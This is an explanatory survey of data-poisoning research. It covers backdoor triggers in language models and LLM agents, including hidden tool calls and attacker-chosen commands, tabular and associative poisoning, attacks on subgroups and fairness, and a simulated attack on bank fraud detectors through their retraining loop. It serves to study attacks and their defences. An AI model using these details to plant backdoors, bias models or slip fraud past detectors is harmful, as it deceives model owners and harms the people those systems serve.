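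Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions, and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

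Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They tested for this using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing each token from 50 equally likely ones. They added the trigger to 300 test prompts and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

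The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not succeed with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the 250 used in each successful attack totaled 420,000 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens (about) | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
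| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, but the effect stayed about the same. The backdoor also appeared at similar stages of training in all models, especially with 500 poisoned documents.

### Why 250 documents worked and 100 did not

A training algorithm processes text in batches and adjusts the model's parameters once per batch. Souly and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that a model needs a certain number of adjustments on poisoned text to learn the rule. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered over a huge training set, nearly every one falls into a different batch, so the model gets about 250 such adjustments, however much clean text lies in between. With 100 documents it gets about 100, which was evidently too few. They tested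 no number in between, so the threshold could lie anywhere from just over 100 to 250.

Some support comes from a second set of experiments with Pythia, an open-source language model with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers resumed training from the halfway point and taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned text between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model was trained on. When each batch contained many poisoned samples, the model needed more of them, as one would expect if the number of adjustments matters.

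The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model. When Souly's team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo (trained the finished model further on a small dataset), the number needed for a success rate above 80% rose from 20 to 90 as they reduced the learning rate by a factor of 16. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one training set-up and one behaviour, and it might be different with other settings.

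The amount of clean data had a small effect in fine-tuning. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model they trained to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, the researchers fitted this curve:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. They caution that slightly different data could have produced a different equation, so the formula is better evidence for the weak influence of n than for the exact numbers.

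General damage to a model follows a different pattern from the effect of a rare trigger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that randomly corrupting training text raises perplexity on clean text roughly as a power of the poisoned share. A plausible reason for the difference is that random corruption competes with clean text about the same things, so their proportion matters, while no clean text competes with a rare trigger.

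### How narrow the learned rule is

To find out what the models had learned, Souly and colleagues also tested triggers that looked similar to the real one. One Llama model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, gave a harmful answer in 96% of cases with the real trigger. It behaved normally in 93% of cases with a similar trigger (its near-trigger accuracy) and in all cases with no trigger. So the model had learned a rule about one specific phrase, and a tester who guessed a slightly different phrase would probably have found nothing.

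The rule can start out broader. In one Pythia test with batches containing only poisoned text, near-trigger accuracy dropped at first, then quickly returned to nearly 100% as training continued on clean text. Poisoning early can therefore help an attacker, because later clean training makes the backdoor harder to notice.

Clean training also weakened the backdoor itself, though slowly. The researchers trained several poisoned Pythia models for at least 1,700 more steps without any poison, and the attack success rate declined at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which one makes a backdoor last longest. In the payment model, records without the code never changed the code's weight, but in a neural network all examples share the same parameters, so training on unrelated text can gradually overwrite a rule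 even if the text never contradicts it.

Examples that do contradict the rule weaken it faster. Fine-tuning the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers brought the rate of the language switch below 30%.

### What has changed since the 250-document result

Souly and colleagues point out that they studied a narrow set of backdoors. Gibberish is easy to learn because almost any disruption of the output counts as gibberish, and models with 13 billion parameters are far smaller than today's leading models. The researchers also did not show that such a backdoor survives the later training stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably concludes that the result makes poisoning of training text more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier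 model to steal data.

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested more complicated behaviour. One of them, *SilentCall*, covers 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, in which the backdoor was a hidden tool call. The runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even where they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Close to the limit, the outcome depended on the random seed. The results confirm the pattern that Souly and colleagues found, but show that the number of poisoned examples needed can be many times higher than in their study.

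Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the first stage of training, then used a full course of clean training to turn the models into command-line agents. The backdoor was meant to make the agents run a command chosen by the attacker. The three models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and each learned from 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts per prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt produced a malicious command.

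| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file paths that share one word | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string of characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command, and on ordinary benchmarks they did as well as unpoisoned ones.

Models of all three sizes saw the same amount of poison, so the larger ones learned more from it or retained more of it through the later stages. In Souly's experiment, the effect was about equal at all sizes. The two findings are compatible because Souly's larger models also had more clean text to learn from. Hu and colleagues' finding gives more reason to worry about models beyond 13 billion parameters, but how far the trend continues is unknown because their largest model was below that size.

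The amount of poison mattered much more than in the gibberish test. When Hu's team reduced the poison to 0.0005% of the tokens, or 2,500 documents, the rare string triggered the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts per prompt. Souly and colleagues needed a tenth as many documents to trigger gibberish. The comparison is loose because the behaviour and the later training differed. Hu's result also comes from a single run.

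The file-path trigger also produced a much broader rule than the phrase in Souly's tests. The 4-billion-parameter model reacted to paths it had never seen almost as often as to paths from the poisoned documents (92.0% against 92.2%, measured after the first of the later training stages). The poisoned documents contained many different paths, and the shared word distinguished them from the clean text. Varied examples teach a model whatever they have in common, while repeating one fixed phrase does not push it to generalise beyond that phrase.

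### Triggers in tables

Most backdoor research uses images or text, where an attacker can add a small patch or phrase without disturbing the rest. Tables are harder to attack because a value outside the normal range stands out, and a categorical column, such as occupation or payment type, allows only a fixed set of entries. Earlier attacks on tables therefore mostly altered numerical columns.

Tajalli and colleagues found a way to include categorical columns in the attack. Their method converts each category into a number based on how often it occurs, computes one small shift for the whole row that pushes the model towards the attacker's label, and converts the result back into valid categories. They tested it on five public datasets with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and with three neural networks designed for tables (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer).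 With 1% of the training rows poisoned, the attack succeeded in more than 90% of cases in most tests, and accuracy on clean rows hardly changed.

The best evidence that categorical columns help the attack comes from two of the datasets, one of census records and one from a bank's marketing campaigns. The table compares the attack's success rates, with 2% of rows poisoned, to those of two attacks that use only numerical columns. These are Tabdoor and an adaptation of BadNets, an early image backdoor.

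| Data | Model | BadNets adaptation | Tabdoor | CatBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | FT-Transformer | 86.8% | 15.2% | 99.6% |
| Census | SAINT | 87.8% | 17.5% | 93.4% |
| Census | TabNet | 53.0% | 2.0% | 97.1% |
| Census | XGBoost | 100.0% | 18.6% | 99.5% |
| Bank marketing | FT-Transformer | 96.0% | 28.8% | 99.9% |
| Bank marketing | SAINT | 95.9% | 78.1% | 100.0% |
| Bank marketing | TabNet | 73.0% | 24.2% | 88.2% |
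| Bank marketing | XGBoost | 99.7% | 99.3% | 97.3% |

CatBack did clearly better on the neural networks, but on XGBoost, random valid values in a few numerical columns worked just as well. A simple trigger can therefore be enough to attack a model trained on tabular data. Tajalli's team used a different model, TabNet, to design the trigger for XGBoost, which shows that an attacker does not need to know what kind of model the victim will train.

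A third dataset contains credit-card payments and has no categorical columns. With "legitimate" as the target, the attack success rate was about 99.9%. This result is hard to interpret because 99.8% of the payments are legitimate anyway and the published formula counts all rows with the trigger, so a model without a backdoor might have scored almost as high. The results are more convincing with "fraud" as the target. With 1% of rows poisoned, all four models classified at least 99.7% of triggered payments as fraud.

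The attacker in these tests had access to the entire training set and could alter any column. A real fraudster can choose the amount and the merchant but usually not the age of the account or the customer's past behaviour, and would have to build a trigger from the columns they can control.

### False links between ordinary features

A backdoor adds a rule about something rare. In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) asked whether an attacker can also change the relationship between two common features. They studied generative models, which produce new data that resembles their training data. Researchers and companies use this synthetic data in place of sensitive records, so a false relationship could pass from the generator to any model later trained on its output.

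Suppose half of the faces in a collection have an open mouth and half wear lipstick, and the two features are independent. Each of the four combinations then makes up 25% of the images. The attacker replaces some images to change these shares as follows.

| | Lipstick | No lipstick |
|---|---|---|
| Open mouth | 25% → 35% | 25% → 15% |
| Closed mouth | 25% → 15% | 25% → 35% |

Half of the faces still have an open mouth and half still wear lipstick, so anyone who counts the features separately will find nothing wrong. But 70% of the people with an open mouth now wear lipstick, up from 50%. Mohus and colleagues measure the link with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for independent features and 1 or −1 for a perfect link. If the attacker moves a share ε into each of the two matching combinations, and the features occur with frequencies u and v and were independent before, the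 coefficient becomes

ε / √(u(1 − u)·v(1 − v))

In the example, this is 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40. The same kind of replacement can remove a real link. In the face collection that Mohus's team used, high cheekbones and being male have a coefficient of about −0.25. By their formula, replacing about 12% of the images, which shifts each combination by about 6 percentage points, would make the two features look independent.

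They trained two kinds of image generator on faces and on photographs of food, with ten clean and ten poisoned models for each setting. They then used automatic classifiers to detect the features in the generated images.

| Features | Generator | Coefficient, clean | Coefficient, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth and lipstick | Diffusion StyleGAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| High cheekbones and male | Diffusion StyleGAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
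| Open mouth and lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| High cheekbones and male | DDPM-IP | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Olive oil and eggs | Diffusion StyleGAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |
| Vanilla extract and baking soda | Diffusion StyleGAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |

All six changes were statistically significant, although the one for olive oil and eggs was tiny. The features appeared about as often as before, and the images looked no worse.

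The attack needs far more poison than a backdoor does, because clean images contain both features in every combination and so directly contradict the false link. To link cheekbones with gender, the researchers replaced 58% of the training images. In tests with open mouths and lipstick, the effect grew roughly in proportion to the share of poisoned images and became significant only above 10%. Few outsiders could replace a tenth of a dataset, but an attacker could do it by publishing a tampered copy of a public one.

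Results were weaker in tests with continuous features, which were the average amounts of red, green and blue in an image. On Diffusion StyleGAN, only one of the six attempts to change a link between two colours had a statistically significant effect at the 5% level. On DDPM-IP, an attempt to strengthen the link between green and blue slightly weakened it.

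## How can a model miss real dangers and still pass its tests?

A model with a backdoor passes ordinary tests because the test cases don't contain the trigger. A poisoned model can also fail on unaltered cases and still score well if those cases are rare, or if the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels.

### How little a rare class counts

Suppose a class makes up a share B of all test cases. The model's recall on that class is r, and it gets a share q of all other cases right. Its accuracy is then

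accuracy = B × r + (1 − B) × q

If poisoning lowers recall from r to r′ and leaves q unchanged, accuracy falls by B × (r − r′). The drop is largest, at B × r, when the model misses every example in the class (r′ = 0).

A bank might test its fraud model on 10,000 payments, of which 100 (1%) are fraud. If a clean model catches 80 of the frauds and wrongly flags 130 honest payments, it makes 150 errors and has an accuracy of 98.5%. A poisoned model that catches no fraud but wrongly flags the same 130 honest payments makes 230 errors and has an accuracy of 97.7%. This drop of 0.8 percentage points is easy to overlook. If the bank tests each month's model on a fresh sample of 1,000 payments, two monthly scores typically differ by about half a point through chance alone.

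A model's accuracy can rise even after it stops recognising fraud, because it will probably flag fewer honest payments too. If its false positives dropped from 130 to 40, it would make 140 errors in total, and its accuracy would rise to 98.6%.

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of this partial compensation. In federated learning, participants train a shared model on their own devices and send only their updated parameters to a central server. In an experiment with 50 participants, the malicious ones relabelled all dogs in their share of the CIFAR-10 images as cats. When 40% of participants were malicious, the model's recall on dogs fell from about 69% to zero. Dogs make up a tenth of the test images, so this loss alone would have lowered accuracy by about 6.9 points, but accuracy fell by only 3.9 points, from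 78.3% to 74.4%.

Cats probably account for most of the difference. In a milder version of the attack, recall on dogs fell by 6.1 points while recall on cats rose by 3.0 points. A model that predicts "cat" more readily also identifies more of the real cats correctly.

### Trucks that sound like cars

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, applied the same reasoning to a system that identifies vehicles by their sound. The data consists of about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at intersections in Melbourne, including about 8,100 cars and only 260 trucks. Dahme relabelled some of the trucks in the training data as cars and trained a small neural network on the altered data, using three random seeds for each setting.

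| Trucks relabelled as cars | Overall accuracy | Test trucks classed as cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | 86.4% | 95.7% |

With 48 false labels, or 0.5% of the data, the network misclassified nearly every truck, but its overall accuracy stayed the same. Dahme concludes that accuracy can never fall by more than the share of the attacked class, whatever the model or the attack. That is true only if the model does no worse on the other classes.

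The unchanged accuracy is puzzling. If the clean network recognised nearly all trucks, missing 95.7% of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. Recall on cars would have had to rise by about three points to offset this. Alternatively, the clean network may already have missed most trucks. A network that always output "car" would score 84.4%, only 3.2 points less than the clean one.

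The size of the effect is odd too. The training set contained about 182 trucks, so 48 flips changed roughly a quarter of their labels. By the label-noise formula, an unmistakable truck recording should still score about 0.74 for "truck". A network trained on so few examples may not follow the formula closely, but a near-total collapse is surprising, and so is the fact that doubling the flips had no further effect. Dahme also tried a backdoor, and the network misclassified 94.87% of trucks whether or not they carried the trigger. Dahme attributes this to too few clean trucks remaining for the network to learn what a truck sounds like. A clean network that already took most trucks for cars would also explain all these results, but that contradicts the "about 0%" in the table. Dahme doesn't report the clean network's recall on trucks, which would settle the question.

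The experiment also has smaller problems. The last row of the table requires 192 flips, more than the number of trucks in the training set. The 94.87% figure equals 37 out of 39, so the test may have included as few as 39 trucks. The accuracy bound follows from arithmetic alone, but the claim that 48 labels were enough to make the model stop recognizing trucks needs replication.

### Recall by class, and wrong test labels

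Reporting recall separately for each class keeps results on common classes from hiding errors on rare ones. In the payment example, accuracy falls by only 0.8 points while recall on fraud falls from 80% to zero. But the test must contain enough cases of the rare class. With only 39 trucks, each one changes recall by 2.6 points, so a moderate decline could easily be due to chance.

Recall by class also depends on correct test labels. Developers usually split one archive at random into training and test data, so false labels in the archive end up in both. Suppose a bank's test set contains 1,000 frauds, but the bank missed 200 of them and recorded them as legitimate. The model catches 720 of the other 800 but none of these 200, because it was trained on similar frauds that were also labeled legitimate. The bank measures a recall of 720/800 = 90%, but the true recall is 720/1,000 = 72%.

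Such a test can also make a better model look worse. Suppose a second model catches the same 720 frauds and 150 of the 200 that the bank missed. Both models wrongly flag 80 honest payments.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Measured recall | 90% | 90% |
| True recall | 72% | 87% |
| Measured precision | 90% | 76% |
| True precision | 90% | 92% |

The test counts the 150 extra frauds as false positives. A bank that trusted these figures would reject the second model because it seems to annoy a larger number of honest customers without catching any more fraud.

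The same thing happens with the gift-card purchases from the earlier example, where an attacker changed 40% of the fraud labels. Of the purchases with a true fraud probability of 0.70, only 42% are labeled "fraud". The poisoned model lets them all pass, which is correct for 58% of them according to the test labels but actually correct for only 30%. A model that flagged them all would be right 70% of the time but score only 42% on the test. Adding more test cases from the same archive would only make the bank more certain of the wrong result. To find the error, the bank needs labels from a source the attacker could not reach.

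### Poisoning one group of cases

Even when the test labels are correct, a model can miss every case of one kind and still have high recall on the class, because recall averages over many kinds of cases. If 80 of a bank's 1,000 frauds involve gift cards, a model that misses all 80 loses at most eight percentage points of recall on fraud.

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) studied attacks of this kind systematically in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their attacker can add to the victim's training data but cannot see or change what is already there. The attacker also has a separate dataset from the same source. The attack has three steps.

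1. The attacker divides their own data into groups of similar cases. They can use recorded features, such as age and education, or train a model of their own and cluster the cases by its internal representation of them.
2. They choose one group as the target.
3. They take examples from that group, give them all the same wrong label and add them to the victim's training data.

The researchers measured the damage on new cases from the target group and on everything outside it. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in the five most affected groups, with one poisoned example for each member of the group. Most tests used 100 groups.

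| Data | Model | Loss in the target group | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Small network | 32.7 points | 1.4 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | VGG-16, all layers trained | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Faces (UTKFace) | VGG-16, last layer trained | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| Faces (UTKFace) | VGG-16, all layers trained | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | BERT, last layers trained | 2.9 | −0.3 |
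| Film reviews (IMDB) | BERT, all layers trained | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| Census records (UCI Adult) | Small network | 34.3 | 1.4 |

VGG-16 is an image network, and BERT is a language model. The attacks were small compared with the whole training set. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, adding 126 images to 25,000 clean ones raised the error rate in one group by 74 percentage points.

These figures come from the groups with the largest losses, so they show what an attacker could achieve with a well-chosen target, not what happens to a typical group. They probably also overstate the damage somewhat, because some groups had few test cases and picking the largest of many noisy results favours those inflated by chance. The damage also depends on what the attacker knows about the victim's model. When the researchers formed the CIFAR-10 groups using a different network from the one under attack, the loss for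 most targets was about 15 or 16 points.

Clustering by a model's last layer worked much better than clustering by raw pixels (32.7 points against 18.7 on the small CIFAR-10 network). A model tends to treat inputs with similar representations alike, so false labels on some of them also affect its predictions for the rest. In the extreme case, a model decides each group separately, using the most common label in it. Whoever supplies more than half of a group's labels then controls the decision for that group. Jagielski and colleagues use this to prove that no automatic defence can protect such a model, because the defence cannot distinguish a poisoned group from one in which the unusual label is correct.

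Real models only partly fit this description, and no group in the experiments fell to zero accuracy. The proof also doesn't apply if people check some of the data. The researchers suggest a diverse, carefully annotated validation set, which would have to include cases from the affected group.

In all three pairs in the table, the model with more trainable parameters lost more in the target groups. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Fragile Giants* with 1,626 poisoning experiments on images and text, and again found larger models considerably more vulnerable. They attribute this to memorisation. A large model can learn a separate rule for a small group. This helps it with rare cases when the labels are right, but it also lets an attacker use wrong labels to damage only that group. A smaller model has to use the same rule for many groups, so the surrounding clean data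 counteracts the poison.

More recent attacks reach the model by other routes. *(A)iSpy* (2026) assumes that the attacker has compromised the computers on which training runs. The attacker flips the target group's labels only during the last two passes through the data, so inspecting the stored dataset would presumably reveal nothing wrong. The attack made the model misclassify almost all of the target group, with a loss of at most 0.7% elsewhere. *Spattack* (2025) targets chosen groups of users in recommender systems that use federated learning.

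### Wider error gaps between demographic groups

If the target is a demographic group, poisoning becomes a form of discrimination, and the totals can hide it well. For example, a hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, and 500 in each group would repay a loan.

| | Clean model, each group | Poisoned model, group A | Poisoned model, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved | 400 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
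| Bad borrowers approved | 100 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Across both groups, the poisoned model approves 800 good borrowers and 200 bad ones, as before. Its overall accuracy, recall and precision are unchanged, and so is its accuracy within each group. But it now rejects 30% of the good borrowers in group B and 10% of those in group A.

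Disparate impact, a common measure of such a gap, is the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the other group. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 indicates a problem. Here the ratio falls from 1 to 0.67.

*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) describes an attack designed to lower this ratio. It uses the same nested optimisation as the earlier attack on support vector machines. The attacker relabels a validation set so that everyone in the disadvantaged group gets the good outcome and everyone in the other group gets the bad one, then searches for training records that make the model err as much as possible against these false labels. The resulting model denies the good outcome to more of the disadvantaged group and grants it to more of the other.

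The researchers tested this on artificial data and on COMPAS, a set of records on 6,167 Florida offenders that is used to predict who will be rearrested. The gaps between groups grew in both cases, with a moderate effect on accuracy. On the artificial data, they grew mainly because more members of the privileged group wrongly received a good outcome. On COMPAS, more members of the disadvantaged group were also wrongly denied one.

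An attacker without access to the victim's model or data could still widen the gaps by designing the attack on a substitute. But on COMPAS, this version became erratic once the poisoned share exceeded about 20%, and accuracy then fell so far that the owner would probably notice. Attacks designed on logistic regression also worked well against support vector machines and naive Bayes, a simple method based on counting, but less well against decision trees and random forests.

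Jagielski and colleagues produced similar gaps without targeting a fairness measure. On the census data, accuracy for Black women with a high-school education fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. On UTKFace, accuracy for one group of Latino and Middle Eastern people fell from 100% to 60%, although the model received only the photographs, with no record of anyone's origin. The initial score of 100% suggests that this group had very few test images.

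Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, found a more general method that doesn't need the gradients of the victim's model. They start from naive Bayes, which computes a score for each possible label y:

score(y) = P(y) × P(group | y) × P(feature 1 | y) × P(feature 2 | y) × …

Suppose a lender's records contain 1,000 approvals and 1,000 refusals, with groups A and B equally common in both. Group membership then has no effect on the score. An attacker adds 100 invented approvals from group A and 100 invented refusals from group B, with all other features filled in at random. A's share of the approvals becomes 600/1,100 and its share of the refusals 500/1,100, so being in A multiplies the odds of approval by 1.2, and being in B divides them by 1.2. To be approved, applicants from A now need about a 45% chance of approval based on their other features, while applicants from B need about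 55%.

With 1,000 invented records of each kind, the factor rises to 3. Chan and Tong prove that the factor grows without limit as the attacker adds more records, while the random entries make the other features uninformative. Eventually, the model approves everyone in A and refuses everyone in B. The proof assumes the attacker can add unlimited invented records, so it doesn't show how much damage a realistic attack would do.

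Their practical attack uses a limited number of records more efficiently. It trains a substitute model to find people whose predicted outcome goes against the unfair rule, such as members of the disadvantaged group whom the model would approve. It then adds copies of their records with the opposite outcome. In tests on several datasets and four types of model, the attack often widened the gaps much more than earlier attacks, while reducing accuracy by a similar or slightly larger amount.

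### False medical knowledge

Language models face the same problem with particular topics. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset for language models. Even a small amount of misinformation can produce a model that could endanger patients, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the results, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* reports that the poisoned models could still do well on common medical benchmarks.

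A poisoned model can pass a test that has few questions on the poisoned topic. Suppose a medical exam has 1,000 questions, five of them on that topic, and the clean model answers four of the five correctly. If the poisoned model gets all five wrong but does equally well on the rest, its score falls by only 0.4 percentage points. Many medical benchmarks are also multiple-choice, so they don't show whether a model makes false claims when it writes freely. Scoring each topic separately would help only if the benchmark had enough questions on the attacker's topic.

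### Some cases are much harder to poison than others

High average success rates can misrepresent what an attacker can do. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, examined clean-label attacks that make a model put one particular image into a chosen wrong class. They attacked 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes, trying each of the nine wrong classes eight times. The attacker knew the model and its training data and could alter 1% of the training images.

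The average success rate was 79%, but the attack succeeded every time for 59% of the combinations of photograph and wrong class, and in fewer than 40% of attempts for 17% of them. An attacker who can choose among many targets will succeed more often than average, while one who needs a particular case may well fail.

To predict which cases are hard, the researchers trained 100 clean models for 40 rounds each and recorded how often the models classified each test image correctly during training. They then compared the 50 aeroplanes classified correctly most often with the 50 classified correctly least often. The attack succeeded in 47% of attempts on the first group and 94% on the second. Part of this difference may not be due to the attack. One car in their tests was classified correctly less than 3% of the time even without poison, so a wrong answer on it after the attack is weak evidence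 that the attack worked.

The difference grew when the attacker had less poison. For photographs of dogs, the success rates were as follows.

| Share of training images altered | Dogs that clean models usually got right | Dogs that clean models often got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

A finished model's confidence can't replace this measure. In attacks meant to make a model misclassify aeroplanes as birds, 47% of attempts succeeded on one group of aeroplanes and 91% on another, although the clean model was more than 99% confident in its answers for both groups.

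Even the better measure works mainly at the extremes. On 200 randomly chosen images, its correlation with the success of the same attack was only −0.14, although it reached −0.51 for a different attack. The measure failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and 500 training images for each. In one test, the attack succeeded in 66% of attempts on the images that should have been hardest and 25% on those that should have been easiest. Xu and colleagues suspect that their models had not learned these classes well enough for the measure to be informative.

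Other plausible signs of vulnerability have also proved unreliable. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rose and others that found no link between a group's size and how easy it was to poison, at least for linear support vector machines. In the federated experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues, relabelling aeroplanes as birds reduced recall on the attacked class more than relabelling dogs as cats did in most CIFAR-10 settings, even though the clean model mistook 200 dogs for cats and only 16 aeroplanes for birds.

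## What happens when a fraud detector is poisoned?

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker could edit the training data or add records with labels of their choice. Fraudsters can rarely do this at a bank, because the bank labels the payments itself. But they can make payments that the bank then labels wrongly.

### How a bank builds and retrains its detector

Fraud detectors compare each payment with the customer's history, because a €900 transfer may be ordinary for a landlord but alarming for a student who has never sent more than €100. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) built several such detectors from an Italian bank's records. Each record contained the amount, the time, the recipient's account and details of the internet connection. These yielded 174 features, such as the total sent to the same recipient in the past 30 days, the gap between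 the amount and the customer's recent average, and whether the customer had used this type of connection before. Each detector used a selection of the most useful features.

Around 1% of transfers in real banking data are fraud, so a bank has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to catch each one. Paladini and colleagues chose their models by a measure that weights a missed fraud k times as heavily as a false alarm, where k is the number of legitimate transfers per fraud. Under that measure, the best threshold for raising an alarm is a fraud probability of 1/(k + 1), which is the base rate of fraud, or about 1%. The resulting detectors caught more than 90% of the frauds in the test data, but between 79% and 88% of their alarms were for legitimate transfers.

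A bank gets its labels from investigators, who usually review only the payments the detector flags, and from customers, who dispute payments they did not make. A payment that the detector doesn't flag and no customer disputes therefore counts as legitimate by default.

Spending habits change, so the bank regularly retrains the detector on new payments. Paladini's team simulated updates every week and every two weeks, and gave each payment a weight that shrinks with its age:

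weight = e^(−age / 182.5 days)

A payment from six months ago thus counts 37% as much as one from today.

### How a missed fraud becomes a training error

Labelling payments as legitimate by default creates a loop.

1. A fraud passes the detector, nobody reports it, and the bank stores it as legitimate.
2. The next model learns from this record and treats similar payments as more normal.
3. A slightly larger fraud now passes, and the bank stores that as legitimate too.

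Suppose a bank's detector scores each transfer to a new recipient. The score is the share of past transfers to new recipients, within €500 of the same amount, that are labelled "fraud". The bank checks any transfer that scores above 0.05. The archive has 400 transfers to new recipients between €1,000 and €2,000, and 21 of them are labelled "fraud", so a €1,500 transfer scores 0.053 and the bank checks it. A €1,200 transfer scores just under 0.05 and goes through unchecked.

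A fraudster now makes 25 transfers of €1,200 from stolen accounts. The bank stores them all as legitimate, and the score at €1,500 falls to 21/425, or 0.049. After the next update, transfers of €1,500 also pass, and these can lower the scores of transfers up to €2,000. With correct labels, the 25 frauds would have raised the score at €1,500 to 46/425, or 0.108.

When a fraud detector is retrained on its own outputs, frauds that slip through by luck corrupt the next version in the same way as deliberate poisoning. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that financial systems keep reusing their outputs as inputs, which lets small errors grow and persist. They list manipulating repeated retraining as one way to gradually shift the decision boundary of a credit or fraud model.

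Even before the detector is retrained, a missed fraud enters the customer's payment history and raises their average payment, so the next large transfer stands out less.

### A simulated attack on six detectors

Paladini and colleagues tested the loop on 475,767 transfers by about 58,500 customers between October 2014 and February 2015. The legitimate transfers were real, and experts had inspected them. The bank's file of real frauds held only 627 transfers, so the researchers added about 4,200 artificial frauds.

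In each simulation, an attacker controlled the accounts of thirty randomly chosen customers for two months. The attacker could see these customers' past payments and send transfers in their name, as banking malware allows. Before sending a fraudulent transfer, the attacker tested it on a substitute detector. If the bank's detector still flagged it, the bank froze the account and the attack on that customer ended. Otherwise, the bank stored the transfer as legitimate and retrained the detector, and the attacker tried larger sums.

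The researchers tested an attacker with no knowledge of the detector, one with partial knowledge (its features and update schedule), and one with full knowledge (an exact copy, including the training data). The table averages the losses over three attack strategies, from cautious to greedy, with the detector updated every two weeks.

| Detector | Honest transfers flagged before the attack | Victims protected (no or partial knowledge) | Average loss, no knowledge | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
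|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with autoencoder | 9.4% | 83–90% | €53,000 | €57,000 | €274,000 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | 84–91% | €55,000 | €81,000 | €294,000 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | 62–77% | €187,000 | €158,000 | €424,000 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | 53–70% | €256,000 | €316,000 | €673,000 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | 54–80% | €267,000 | €276,000 | €502,000 |
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | 57–67% | €291,000 | €251,000 | €920,000 |

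(An autoencoder is a network that learns what typical records look like and reacts to unusual ones.)

With no or partial knowledge, the attacker stole between €41,995 and €388,342 on average, depending on the detector and the strategy, or about €1,400 to €12,900 per targeted customer. The detectors protected between 53% and 91% of the victims, although the lower figure is 55% in the paper's summary. These percentages overstate the protection, because a victim counts as protected once the detector catches one fraud on the account, even if others got through before it. Between 49% and 83% of the frauds the attacker submitted got through.

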